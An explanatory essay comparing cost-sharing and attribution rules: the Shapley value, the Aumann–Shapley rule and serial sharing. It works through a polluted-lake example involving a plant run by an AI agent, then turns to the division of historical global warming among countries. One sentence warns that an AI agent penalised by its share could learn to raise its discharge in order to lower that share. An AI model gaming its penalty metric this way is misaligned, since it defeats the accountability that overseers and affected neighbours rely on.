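Suppose the plant releases x units of warm water and the farm y units of fertiliser, and together they feed an algal bloom that does damage of x × y². With x = 1 and y = 3, the damage is 9. It does not depend on any total, so the last condition does not apply directly. But algebra turns the damage into pieces that each depend on one total:

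x y² = [ (x + 2y)³ − 2(x + y)³ + x³ − 6y³ ] / 6

In the piece (x + 2y)³, half a unit of fertiliser has the same effect as one unit of warm water. The condition on units means we can count the fertiliser in half-units, which gives 6 half-units of fertiliser and 1 unit of warm water. The plant therefore gets one seventh of the piece and the farm gets six sevenths. The other pieces work in the same way.

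| Piece | Value | Plant | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 2y)³ | 343 | 49 | 294 |
| −2(x + y)³ | −128 | −32 | −96 |
| x³ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −6y³ | −162 | 0 | −162 |
| Sum | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Sum divided by 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The plant's share is 3 and the farm's is 6, the same as the integral formula gives. Samet and Tauman prove the general case in a similar way. Every polynomial can be written as a combination of powers of such weighted totals, and polynomials approximate any smooth cost function closely enough to determine the shares uniquely.

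They also show that, without completeness, the remaining four conditions allow any weighting of the marginal effects along the path, including one that puts all the weight on the end point. That weighting gives marginal-cost pricing, which economists favour for its effect on incentives. In the lake example, it would charge 30 per unit, or 300 in total for 100 of damage.

The theorem's persuasiveness depends mostly on the condition about equal units, which comes close to assuming the answer in the lake example. Sun and Sundararajan report that Friedman and Moulin consider the condition not very natural, because it applies only to functions that depend on the total alone.

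In his own chapter of the volume, Young considers a firm that judges each division's manager by the costs it assigns to that division. If a manager finds a way to lower the division's marginal cost at every level of output, the assigned cost should not go up. This condition and a form of symmetry also single out the Aumann–Shapley rule. The Shapley value meets the marginal cost condition too, so the difference between the two rules must lie in the symmetry condition. The disagreement is again about what to treat as equal, which is actors under the Shapley value and units under the Aumann–Shapley rule. When the waste is chemically identical and the harm depends only on the total, it is hard to see why one unit should count for more than another because of who released it.

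### Where it differs from the Shapley value

For the algal bloom, the Shapley value gives the plant and the farm 4.5 each, because whichever arrives second adds all 9. The Aumann–Shapley rule gives the plant one third and the farm two thirds, because the bloom responds more strongly to fertiliser. Doubling the fertiliser quadruples the damage, while doubling the warm water only doubles it.

Both answers are defensible. The Shapley value suits the question of whether each actor should have taken part at all, because it compares situations with and without an actor's whole contribution. The Aumann–Shapley rule suits questions about amounts, such as how much of the bloom to assign to each discharge when both firms were always going to release something.

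If the damage were simply x × y, both rules would assign half to each contribution. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules agree for every choice of starting and final amounts exactly when the effect function is a sum of two kinds of terms: functions of a single contribution, and products of different contributions, each raised only to the first power. The product x × y has this form, but x × y² and the cube in the lake do not.

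The rules also use different information. In the workshop, the Shapley value needs only the costs of making all of A, all of B, both or neither. It assigns $220 to A and $780 to B, so A's share is still well above the $73 it gets under the Aumann–Shapley rule. Mirman, Tauman and Zang object that these four costs leave out everything that happens at intermediate levels of output, including how long both products fit on the cheap machine as output grows.

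The Aumann–Shapley rule has the opposite limitation. It uses only situations in which every contribution has shrunk by the same fraction, so it leaves out what would happen if one actor were missing and the others were at full size. This restriction greatly reduces the computation. For twenty actors, checking each one's marginal effect at a hundred points along the path takes about two thousand evaluations of the effect function, while the Shapley value takes about a million.

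### Splitting, merging and copying actors

Suppose the workshop's accountants start to list product B as two products, C and D, with 10 and 190 units, while production and costs stay the same. Mirman, Tauman and Zang show that A's Shapley share nevertheless falls from $220 to $190, while C is charged $90 and D $720, which together is $30 more than B was charged. The Aumann–Shapley shares do not change, because a unit of C has the same marginal cost as a unit of D at every point on the path.

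The same thing happens in the lake. Listing the factory as two actors of 3 units each raises its Shapley total from 55.8 to 59.4. The farm's share falls from 32.4 to 29.7, and the plant's from 11.8 to 10.9. If instead the plant's AI agent runs as two copies that release half a unit each, the plant's total rises from 11.8 to about 12.0, or to about 12.2 with a thousand copies.

| How the account lists the actors | Plant's Shapley total | Plant's Aumann–Shapley total |
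|---|---|---|
| Factory, farm, plant | 11.8 | 10 |
| Factory as two actors, farm, plant | 10.9 | 10 |
| Factory, farm, plant as two copies | 12.0 | 10 |
| Factory and farm as one company, plant | 13.6 | 10 |

An actor that splits in two can be assigned two portions of the joint damage instead of one, as with the plant's operator and agent. In the lake example, splitting raises the actor's total share, which gives polluters a reason to merge. With other effect functions, splitting can lower that share, which gives them a reason to split.

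This is manageable for factories, because building a second one takes years and a court can disregard a reorganisation that exists only on paper. An operator can start a second copy of an AI agent in seconds, and may run three copies at night and three hundred at noon to keep up with demand. If the copies share one model and one set of instructions, there may be no good answer to how many agents there are. Under the Shapley value, the account keeper would still need an answer, and the neighbours' shares would change whenever the number of copies did. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the account keeper needs to know only how much the copies released in total.

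This protection covers splits of a quantity, such as one unit of waste into two halves, but not splits into parts that have no effect without each other. Suppose the account lists the plant's operator and its AI agent as two actors, and the plant's waste is the product of their contributions, each equal to 1 at full size. Halfway along the path, both contributions are one half, so the plant releases only a quarter of a unit. The Aumann–Shapley shares become 57.1 for the factory, 28.5 for the farm and 7.2 each for the operator and the agent. The plant's total rises from 10 to 14.4, although it still releases one unit of waste at full size.

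Teams of AI agents will often have this second structure. For example, a planning agent and an agent that carries out its plans are both necessary for the same discharge, whereas two copies that handle separate orders divide a quantity between them. An account keeper could avoid the problem by first calculating the whole plant's share from the waste it released, then dividing that share within the plant.

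The rule also needs contributions that can vary continuously, such as an amount of waste. Deleting a file, however, is a yes-or-no choice. For such choices, Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 how to build a smooth function to which the Aumann–Shapley rule can apply. The result is the Shapley value of the original game, so the rule then offers no advantage over it.

### Does proportional sharing treat clean actors fairly?

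When the cost depends only on the total released, the Aumann–Shapley rule charges the same amount for every unit, so each actor pays in proportion to what it releases. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2026) object to this in *Tight Guarantees in the Commons* with an example. A group can pollute up to some total without harm, but must pay for cleaning beyond it. If the others push the group over that limit, an actor that stayed within an equal share of the harmless total still has to pay.

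In the lake example, suppose that 9 units of waste do no harm and that removing the tenth costs 100. An equal share of the harmless total is 3 units. The factory releases 6, the farm 3 and the plant 1, so if everyone had released only as much as the farm or the plant, there would have been nothing to clean up. The Aumann–Shapley rule still assigns 60 to the factory, 30 to the farm and 10 to the plant. The Shapley value does worse by this standard, assigning a third of the cost to each, because the limit is crossed only when all three are present.

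Bogomolnaia and Moulin instead propose capping each actor's payment at an equal share of what the cost would be if everyone released as much as that actor does. When damage rises faster than waste, these caps always add up to at least the whole cost. In the original lake, the plant's cap is 0.9, a third of the damage from 3 units. Its Aumann–Shapley share is 10, more than ten times the cap.

Serial cost sharing respects these caps. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, define it by starting with the smallest contribution:

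1. The plant pays a third of the damage that would occur if all three released 1 unit. That is a third of 2.7, or 0.9.
2. The farm pays the same 0.9, plus half of the extra damage when it and the factory go from 1 unit to 3. The total waste rises from 3 to 7 units and the damage from 2.7 to 34.3, so the farm pays 16.7.
3. The factory pays the farm's 16.7 plus all of the remaining damage, from 34.3 to 100, which makes 82.4.

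A polluter's share does not depend on how far larger polluters exceed its level. If the factory doubled its discharge, the plant would still pay 0.9.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also describe a version that starts from the largest contribution and works down. In the lake example, it would charge the factory 194.4 and pay the farm 10.8 and the plant 83.6. An authority that wanted to reward restraint might approve of charging the factory and paying the other two, but few would accept paying the plant 83.6 for releasing a unit of waste.

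The clean actor has a real grievance if the actors have equal claims to the lake's capacity to absorb waste. The plant has then used less than its share and the factory much more, and serial sharing follows naturally. Without such claims, the plant's unit is as harmful as any other, and there is no reason to place it on the part of the curve where each unit adds the least harm.

But equal claims require a count of claimants, which makes serial sharing hard to apply to software. If the plant runs its agent as two copies, the serial rule charges them a total of 0.4 instead of 0.9. With a thousand copies, the total falls to 0.1. The factory could also cut its share from 82.4 to 65.6 by splitting into two firms. An authority could give claims to people or licensed sites instead of agents, but it would then have to defend its list of claimants each time a firm reorganised. For an account of what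 AI agents have done, the proportional rule seems the safer default, with any allowance for small polluters made as a separate, visible exemption.

### Other paths, other rules

The three rules differ only in how they imagine the contributions growing. As Kamble and Walrand (2018), in *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource*, set them out, the Aumann–Shapley rule follows the straight line from zero to the actual amounts. The serial rule raises all contributions by equal amounts and stops each one when it reaches its actual size. The Shapley value averages over the paths that raise one contribution to full size before starting on the next. (Economists call it the Shapley–Shubik method when the contributions are amounts.)

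Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, links each path to a way of rationing a scarce good. Suppose the lake could take only 5 units and the authority had to ration them. It could let each polluter release half of what it wanted, which corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule. It could give each the same amount, capped at what it wanted, which corresponds to serial sharing. Or it could draw lots and serve polluters in that order until the 5 units ran out, which corresponds to the Shapley value. Someone unsure which rule to use could start by asking which rationing scheme seems fair in their case.

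No choice of path meets every condition one might want. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin studied four such conditions for rules that, like these, divide each cost in a sum separately and charge nothing to an actor that has no effect. Each rule meets two of the four.

| Condition | Shapley value | Aumann–Shapley rule | Serial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the units of measurement changes no share | Yes | Yes | No |
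| Raising a contribution never lowers that actor's share | Yes | No | Yes |
| When only the total matters, shares are proportional | No | Yes | No |
| When only the total matters, a cap protects small contributors | No | No | Yes |

The serial rule's dependence on units is a serious problem when the contributions are different substances. In the algal bloom example, with 1 unit of warm water and 3 of fertiliser, the rule assigns the plant 0.33 out of a total effect of 9. If the farm reports its fertiliser in units three times as large, both contributions are 1 and the plant's share rises to 3. A share that depends on the farm's choice of unit is indefensible, so the rule is usable only where a natural common unit exists.

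The Aumann–Shapley rule fails in a less obvious and more troubling way, because an actor can lower its share by releasing more. Suppose each unit of fertiliser does 4 units of damage for each unit of warm water, but warm water beyond the first unit has no further effect. If the farm releases 3 units of fertiliser and the plant releases 1 unit of warm water, the damage is 12 and each gets a share of 6. If the plant releases 2 units instead, the damage is still 12, but the plant's share falls to 3 and the farm's rises to 9. On the straight path, the warm water now reaches its limit at the halfway point, when only 1.5 units of fertiliser are present. After that its marginal effect is zero, so the rest of the damage is assigned to the farm.

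The plant would have halved its share by doubling its discharge. An AI agent whose penalty equals its share could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. The problem cannot arise in the original lake, because each extra unit does more harm than the one before. According to Sun and Sundararajan, James Redekop noted in an unpublished 1996 paper that the Aumann–Shapley rule avoids this problem when marginal costs are increasing. If an effect levels off, an account keeper should check whether larger contributions can lower a share before using the rule.

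### From sharing costs to explaining changes

Cost sharing divides a total cost, starting from a point where every contribution is zero. Many questions about causes are instead about what explains a change, such as the difference between last year's damage and this year's when some contributions rose and others fell. Sun and Sundararajan call this the attribution problem. They keep the same formula but let the path run from any initial values to any final ones, and they replace each contribution in front of the integral with the change in that contribution.

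In one of their examples, a firm buys a part from abroad, and its spending is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its marginal effect at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. The Aumann–Shapley formula gives about 8.6 to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. The firm could use such figures to judge its purchasing department without blaming it for changes in the exchange rate.

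Dividing each year's total from zero and subtracting, instead of using the new formula, can assign part of an increase to sources that did not change. Suppose only the factory and the farm were at the lake last year, and their 9 units did 72.9 of damage, with shares of 48.6 for the factory and 24.3 for the farm. This year the plant arrives, and the shares are 60 for the factory, 30 for the farm and 10 for the plant. Subtraction assigns 11.4 of the increase to the factory and 5.7 to the farm, although neither changed anything. The path from last year to this year gives the plant the entire increase of 27.1. Sun and Sundararajan explain that subtraction in effect takes the lake from last year's state back to clean water and then up to this year's state.

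Both divisions are correct, but they measure different things. The plant is responsible for all of the change since last year and for a tenth of the total damage. Anyone who reports one of these figures should specify which one it is.

Shares can also be negative here. Suppose the factory cuts its waste from 7 units to 6 while the plant goes from 0 to 2 and the farm stays at 3. The total rises from 10 units to 11 and the damage from 100 to 133.1. The average marginal effect between those totals is 33.1 per unit, so the plant gets 66.2 and the factory −33.1. The factory's negative share is correct because its cut reduced the damage, although a cost-sharing rule would not normally produce a negative bill.

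The sign of a share is harder to interpret when the same contribution can help or harm. Suppose the factory releases acid, the farm releases lime, which neutralises it, and the damage is the square of the difference between the two amounts. With 6 units of acid and 3 of lime, the damage is 9, and the shares are 18 for the factory and −9 for the farm. Crediting the farm seems fair, since the damage would have been 36 without its lime. But the same lime in a lake without acid would have caused damage of 9, so the farm's negative share depends as much on the factory's release as on its own.

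The choice of variables can even change the sign of a share. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on ordinary websites. The price of a search click doubles from $1 to $2, and the price of a website click doubles from 1 cent to 2. Search clicks stay at 100, while website clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises by $299. If the formula uses the two prices separately, higher prices account for about $150 of that. If it uses the average price per click, which has fallen because most clicks are now the cheap kind, price appears to have reduced spending by about $2,400. Both sets of shares add up to $299, but only the first makes sense, because both prices doubled. A record of an AI agent's side effects could have the same problem if it used averages over many different kinds of action.

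Sun and Sundararajan write that it is also unclear whether the uniqueness results for cost sharing, which single out the Aumann–Shapley rule, still hold for attribution, although they suspect that suitably modified versions do. They raise the more basic difficulty that the cost-sharing theorems concern rules that must work for every possible cost function, while whoever divides an actual effect already knows which function applies. Several rules may meet all the conditions for that one function.

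They could prove only a narrower result. They replaced the condition about equal units with weaker ones, including that the rule treat the variables equally and that the shares not depend on where a scale has its zero, so that temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same shares. For effect functions made up of single-contribution terms and simple products, exactly one rule meets these conditions, and the Aumann–Shapley rule and the Shapley value both reduce to it. For every other function, the two rules give different results, though both meet the conditions.

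The lake is one of those other functions, so these weaker conditions don't determine whether the plant's share should be 10 or 11.8. The authority has to decide whether equal units of waste should count equally regardless of how many actors released them. If software copies are among those actors, there is a strong practical reason to count the units equally.

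## Dividing global warming among countries

In 1997, during negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, Brazil proposed basing the targets on how much each country had contributed to past warming. *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (2001), a report by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), describes the plan. The developed countries would together cut their emissions to 30 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020. An agreed climate model would estimate how much each of them had raised the global temperature, and each country's share of the cut would be proportional to its estimate. A country that missed its target would pay for every excess tonne, and the money would fund projects in developing countries.

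The negotiators did not adopt the formula. They replaced the penalty fund with the Clean Development Mechanism and passed the rest of the proposal to the convention's scientific advisers. According to Enting's *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, the proposal was politically significant partly because one formula could apply to every country. Developed countries would act first because of their long history of emissions, and developing countries would join as their contributions grew.

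Brazil's first calculation wrongly assumed that extra gas warms the planet by the same further amount every year for as long as it stays in the air. The warming levels off because a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. *Attribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Concentrations and Radiative Forcing* (Enting, 1998) compared Brazil's assumption with a response that fades over about 37 years. Brazil's version overstated the warming from slowly growing emissions, such as the United Kingdom's, by a factor of almost 3, and understated the warming from fast-growing emissions, such as South Korea's, by a factor of almost 2. The error was in the effect function, so changing the sharing rule could not have fixed it.

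After Brazil corrected the model, 13 research groups ran their own models on the same emissions from 1890 to 2000 for the UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change* (2002). Their estimates of the OECD's share of the warming ranged from 39 to 47 per cent, with ten of them between 40 and 42. Britain, Brazil and Germany then set up an expert group called MATCH, which produced the regional shares of den Elzen and colleagues and the national shares of Höhne and colleagues. The three governments concluded in the UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* (2006) that the method was robust for long-lived greenhouse gases.

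### Why contributions to warming do not simply add up

The heat that carbon dioxide traps rises with the logarithm of its concentration, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where it absorbs best. The standard formula is

F = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

where F is the radiative forcing in watts per square metre, C is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is roughly the concentration before industrialisation. Going from 280 to 420 parts per million adds 2.17 watts. Another 140 parts per million add only 1.54.

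By contrast, oceans and plants take up a smaller fraction of carbon dioxide as total emissions grow, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. *Responsibility for Past and Future Global Warming* (den Elzen, Schaeffer and Eickhout, 2002) found that allowing for changes in the carbon cycle generally lowered the developed countries' share of warming. Allowing for the saturating absorption of infrared radiation has the opposite effect, because it gives more weight to early emissions. The carbon-cycle effect was larger, but the saturation effect grows over time, and the two almost cancel by the end of this century.

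These offsetting effects leave warming nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. Climate scientists identified this relationship in 2009, and Wheatley points out that it removes most of the difficulty of dividing the warming from carbon dioxide among countries. If every tonne adds the same warming whatever else is in the air, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule all give the same shares.

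Methane lasts only about 12 years in the air, so the warming it causes today depends mainly on recent emissions rather than the total since 1850. Its forcing rises with the square root of its concentration, so the marginal effect falls as the concentration rises. In 1850 the concentration was about 42 per cent of today's, so the marginal effect was 1/√0.42, or about 1.5, times what it is now. Wheatley gives the difference as 55 per cent.

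If today's methane concentration is set to 1, the 1850 concentration was 0.42. The increase raised the square root of the concentration from 0.648 to 1, an average of 0.607 per unit of added methane. The marginal effect was 0.77 in 1850 and is 0.5 today. If many small countries emit the methane, removing them one at a time credits each with about 82 per cent of the average effect, so the leave-one-out figures add up to about 18 per cent less than methane's total forcing. Leave-one-in uses the 1850 marginal effect and overshoots the total by 27 per cent.

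The curve for methane's forcing is concave in the standard mathematical sense because its slope falls, although Wheatley calls it convex. Leave-one-out assigns too little when the effect is concave, as it is here, and too much when it is convex, as with the lake's damage.

Air pollutants complicate the division further. Sulphur emissions form reflective particles that cool the planet by an estimated 0.5 to 0.8 °C. Emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and other gases change how long methane lasts, because they affect the amount of hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule in the air that reacts with methane and breaks it down. One country's emissions of these gases can therefore alter the warming caused by another country's methane.

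### The rules that climate scientists use

Most studies use leave-one-out with a simple climate model. If the figures do not add up to the total warming, some researchers rescale them. Wheatley cites Li and colleagues (2025), who raised every country's figure by 3 per cent if 3 per cent of the warming was missing.

The differential method instead measures the effect of one more tonne. Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, writes the warming that it assigns to country j as

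Tⱼ = ∫ Eⱼ(t) × S(t) dt

where Eⱼ(t) is the country's emissions in year t, and S(t) is the sensitivity, the extra warming in a chosen year from one more tonne emitted in year t. The analyst first runs the model with the world's actual emissions and calculates S for every past year. Multiplying a country's emissions in each year by that year's sensitivity and adding up the results gives its figure. Each gas has its own sensitivity curve, but the same curves serve for every country and every starting date, which makes the method very cheap.

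For carbon dioxide, S drops in the last years before the chosen date because the climate responds slowly. For methane, S is high only for fairly recent years because methane decays.

In the lake example, the differential method amounts to marginal-cost pricing. It charges 30 per unit of waste, which comes to 180 for the factory, 90 for the farm and 30 for the plant. Leave-one-out gives a similar figure for a small actor like the plant (27.1) but a much lower one for a large actor like the factory (93.6). Wheatley and others use "marginal" for leave-one-out, while Enting uses it for the differential method, so readers comparing studies need to check which calculation the word refers to.

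The differential figures need not add up to the total either, because the sensitivity is measured only at the end of the path, where all emissions have their actual size. The experts who met for the UNFCCC in 2001 suggested normalising the figures, which means multiplying them all by the factor that makes them add up to the total. For the lake this gives 60, 30 and 10, the same as the Aumann–Shapley rule, because the damage depends only on the total waste. The two methods give different results when countries emit different gases. Methane's marginal effect has fallen a long way since 1850, while carbon dioxide's has hardly changed. A sensitivity measured at today's concentrations therefore undervalues methane relative to carbon dioxide, and multiplying every figure by the same factor does not correct this.

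The time-sliced method also avoids missing or double-counting warming, by adding emissions in the order in which they occurred. An analyst runs the model with all emissions stopping in 1960, then in 1980, and so on. The difference between two successive runs is the warming due to the emissions in those 20 years. These differences always sum to the total because each one starts where the previous one ended. If the slices are thin enough, warming rises almost linearly with emissions within each slice, so it is reasonable to divide that slice's warming among countries in proportion to their emissions.

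Enting had already compared this kind of historical accounting with a simpler alternative in 1998. Both versions start from each country's contribution Cⱼ to the extra carbon dioxide in the air. The simpler one divides the total forcing in proportion to those contributions. The historical one follows the contributions as they changed over time and divides each small increase in forcing as it happened:

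Fⱼ = ∫ (∂f/∂C) × (∂Cⱼ/∂t) dt

Here f is the forcing as a function of the total concentration. This has the same form as the Aumann–Shapley integral, but the path is the real history of the atmosphere instead of a straight line. When the forcing depends only on the total concentration, a straight line divides the forcing in proportion to the contributions.

Suppose an early group of countries raises carbon dioxide from 280 to 420 parts per million and then stops, and a late group raises it from 420 to 560. The total forcing is 3.71 watts per square metre. If none of the gas has left the air, the methods divide this forcing as follows.

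| Method | Early group | Late group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential, not normalised | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.54 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Straight path (Aumann–Shapley) | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Historical path | 2.17 | 1.54 | 3.71 |

The historical path assigns the early group a share about 40 per cent larger for the same amount of gas. Enting found the same pattern in real emissions. Forest clearing accounts for a larger share of the projected forcing than of the extra carbon dioxide, because much of the clearing happened when the concentration was lower and each tonne had more effect.

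The argument for this method is that it uses the order in which countries actually emitted, so no one has to imagine a different one. The early group's gas did add 2.17 watts when it entered the air. But the molecules from both groups now trap the same amount of heat, and removing either group's gas today would reduce the forcing by the same 1.54 watts. It seems odd to assign a late emitter a smaller share because others had already polluted. With an effect like the lake's damage, the same method assigns latecomers a larger share. If the factory came first, the farm second and the AI plant last, the plant would be assigned 27.1, almost three times its share under the Aumann–Shapley rule.

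Another approach avoids the problem by treating methane's effect on warming as linear. Jones and colleagues convert methane emissions into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide with a formula called GWP*, which accounts for methane's short life. Wheatley objects that such formulas become less reliable over long periods in which the concentration changes greatly, as it has since 1850.

### How much the choice of rule matters

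Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tested seven ways of dividing the warming. They judged two of them best suited to the task, the time-sliced method and a marginal method based on derivatives. (Enting later recommended the simpler differential formula above, because their own version was more complicated and had no obvious advantage.)

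The methods typically differed by no more than a few per cent. The differences were largest for regions with unusual emission histories, since a region that emits at the same times as everyone else gets much the same share under any method. For shares of the warming in 2000, the choice of method produced a range about one fifth as wide as the range from all the other choices combined, including the climate model, the gases and the feedbacks.

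This is good evidence that a negotiator should worry first about which emissions to count, and Wheatley's newer figures support that conclusion. With the default settings of his climate model, China's share of the warming is 0.0972 °C by the Shapley value and 0.0976 °C by leave-one-out. In the dataset of Jones and colleagues, China's contribution is 0.20 to 0.22 °C, about twice as much. Most of the gap arises because Wheatley's figures here include the cooling from sulphur but leave out land use, while those of Jones and colleagues do the reverse. The gap is proportionally larger for India, whose contribution is 0.008 °C in Wheatley's calculation and at least 0.04 °C in the dataset.

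The choice of rule makes little difference for global warming because most of the warming comes from carbon dioxide, whose effect is close to linear. It matters much more in the lake, where the tenth unit of waste does 271 times as much damage as the first, and the plant's figure ranges from 0.1 by leave-one-in to 30 by the differential method. Anyone who applies these methods to another kind of harm therefore needs to check how far its effect function is from linear before assuming that the choice of rule matters little.

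### A Shapley division of warming

Wheatley's study applies the Shapley value to the warming between 1851 and 2022. The actors are 14 groups of countries that negotiate together at UN climate talks, plus international shipping and aviation. Some countries belong to several groups, so Wheatley assigns each of these to its smallest group. Brazil, for example, is grouped with Argentina and Uruguay rather than with China, India and South Africa, its partners in the larger BASIC group.

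The effect function is Hector, a simple climate model fast enough to run millions of times. Because nobody knows the exact values of its settings, such as how strongly the planet responds to extra carbon dioxide, Wheatley generated many versions and kept 256 that were consistent with the observed warming of about 1.03 °C for 2003 to 2022. Each version calculates the warming for all 32,768 possible combinations of the 15 actors. The total of about 8.4 million calculations took 154 hours on a 64-core machine.

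The table gives the average results for the main groups in thousandths of a degree, without emissions from land use.

| Group | Shapley share | Leave-one-out | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group (the United States and other large industrial emitters) | 280 | 271 | −3.3 |
| European Union | 119 | 116 | −2.7 |
| BASIC (China, India, South Africa) | 111 | 110 | about 0 |
| Economies in Transition | 77 | 74 | −3.7 |
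| Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay | 39 | 34 | −11.1 |
| Arab States | 38 | 35 | −8 |
| Bolivarian Alliance (a group of Latin American countries) | 18.1 | 15.6 | −14 |
| All 15 actors | 762 | 739 | −3.2 |

The percentages are medians over the 256 versions, so they do not exactly match the averages beside them. International shipping and aviation have a share of about −10 because ships long burned high-sulphur fuel, but the uncertainty is as large as the figure.

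Leave-one-out leaves 23 thousandths of a degree unassigned. That sounds negligible, but it equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. The gap is largest for groups that emit a lot of methane. Wheatley also calculated the shares of three individual countries with large methane emissions:

| Country | Methane's share of its warming (%) | Shapley share | Leave-one-out | Difference (%) |
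|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 71 | 2.30 | 1.98 | −13.8 |
| Uruguay | 78 | 1.34 | 1.15 | −14 |
| Ireland | 38 | 1.81 | 1.65 | −8.6 |

For these countries and the three methane-heavy groups, leave-one-out falls short by 8 to 14 per cent. Wheatley attributes the whole shortfall to methane. New Zealand's shortfall is 13.8 per cent and methane accounts for 71 per cent of its warming, so leave-one-out would understate methane warming by about 20 per cent. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for Uruguay and 23 per cent for Ireland. It assumes that leave-one-out is accurate for everything else, which is only approximately true because nitrous oxide also saturates. Wheatley's explanation is still convincing, because these figures are close to the 18 per cent that the square-root formula alone gives.

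These figures also allow a test of rescaling. Raising every leave-one-out value by 3.1 per cent makes the averages sum to 762. The Umbrella Group then gets 279, almost exactly its Shapley share, but Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay get 35 instead of 39, and New Zealand gets 2.04 instead of 2.30. Rescaling works for groups with an average mix of gases but recovers only a small part of the missing warming for methane emitters. It produces the right total by attributing some of the warming from New Zealand's methane to countries that emit mostly carbon dioxide.

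The uncertainties are large, but they affect the two methods in similar ways. The Umbrella Group's share is 280 with a standard deviation of 23, which is larger than its 9-point gap from leave-one-out. But both methods use the same settings within each version of the model, and the gap stays close to 3.3 per cent. BASIC's share is less certain, with a standard deviation of 30, because China and India emit a lot of sulphur and nobody knows precisely how much it cools the planet. When Wheatley kept only versions with weaker sulphur cooling, BASIC's share rose from 111 to 132, and leave-one-out missed 3.9 per cent of the total instead of 3.2.

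Early methane data are another weak point, because the emissions dataset has no national methane figures before 1970. Wheatley estimated them from the global total and each country's share in 1970. The gap matters little, because methane from that time has long since decayed. Changing New Zealand's pre-1970 methane emissions by 25 per cent either way changed the warming attributed to it in 2022 by less than 1 per cent.

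Adding land use changes the results far more than switching between leave-one-out and the Shapley value. The share of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay rises from 39 to 92, and BASIC overtakes the European Union, 141 to 121. Leave-one-out becomes more accurate because deforestation adds carbon dioxide, which lowers methane's share of the warming. No methane-heavy country or group then falls short by more than 10 per cent.

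Wheatley concludes that Ireland and New Zealand are somewhat further over their fair share of warming than earlier work suggested, and that Brazil and Uruguay are closer to using up theirs. He also expects the part of the warming that depends on the sharing rule to grow, because methane and nitrous oxide will make up more of the remaining emissions as countries cut carbon dioxide towards zero.

### Are Shapley shares the true ones?

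Wheatley writes that a country's "true" warming can be identified with its Shapley value. The quotation marks are needed because he defends the rule as a bargain that reasonable parties would accept. He illustrates it with a world of two players, the Global North and the Global South. The North, which emits more, is better off if everyone uses leave-one-in, while the South is better off if everyone uses leave-one-out. They agree to average the two methods, which with two players gives exactly the Shapley value.

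For example, suppose the North releases 9 units of a gas and the South releases 1, and the effect is the square root of the total.

| Method | North's share (%) |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-in, rescaled | 75 |
| Shapley value | 82 |
| Aumann–Shapley rule | 90 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 93 |

The South could reasonably reject an 82 per cent share for the North, arguing that the North released 90 per cent of an identical gas and should therefore carry 90 per cent of the effect. Physics gives no reason to prefer splitting the difference to counting every unit equally. Real negotiations also depend on power and on what each side can do if the talks fail.

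The Shapley result also depends on treating the North as one actor. If the account lists it as nine countries with 1 unit each, each of the ten identical countries gets an equal share, and the North's total rises from 82 to 90 per cent. Whoever draws up the list can therefore shift 8 per cent of the effect without changing anyone's emissions. One reviewer of Wheatley's paper objected, in the published peer reviews, that it did not discuss how grouping countries affects the results.

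Grouping countries seems to have little effect on their shares of actual warming. With the model's default settings, Wheatley reports that the European Union's share is 116.9 thousandths of a degree when the other actors are mostly individual countries and 116.8 when they are negotiating groups. This result is reassuring but limited, because the European Union is a single actor in both calculations and emits mostly carbon dioxide.

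The square-root formula for methane is a harder test. A country that accounts for a tenth of the methane added since 1850 has a Shapley share of a tenth of the extra forcing if it and the rest of the world are both divided into very many small emitters. If the country and the rest of the world are treated as only two actors, its share is about 3 per cent higher. Even this extreme regrouping matters less than the 18 per cent that leave-one-out misses. The objection therefore refutes the claim that Shapley shares are uniquely correct, but it does little to weaken Wheatley's practical finding that leave-one-out attributes too little forcing to methane emitters.

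Computation is a more practical obstacle, because the exact calculation for 200 countries would require more than 10^60 model runs. Wheatley therefore works with at most about 20 actors at a time. An analyst can estimate the shares with far fewer runs by drawing orders of arrival at random and averaging over them. A thousand random orders of 200 countries would need about 200,000 runs, compared with 8.4 million in Wheatley's main calculation, although small countries' shares would be less precise.

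Wheatley also tests the average of leave-one-out and leave-one-in as a shortcut for any number of actors. For 21 countries plus shipping and aviation, the average is within about 3 per cent of the Shapley value for nearly all the countries. The United States gets 191.8 instead of 191.1 and Brazil 26.0 instead of 25.4. The largest percentage errors are for actors with shares close to zero.

The shortcut works because the climate involves little interaction among three or more countries at once. In the lake example, the shortcut assigns 57.6 to the factory, 34.2 to the farm and 13.6 to the plant, which add up to 105.4. This total is 5.4 too high because 10.8 of the damage arises only when all three polluters are present, and the average counts that damage one and a half times.

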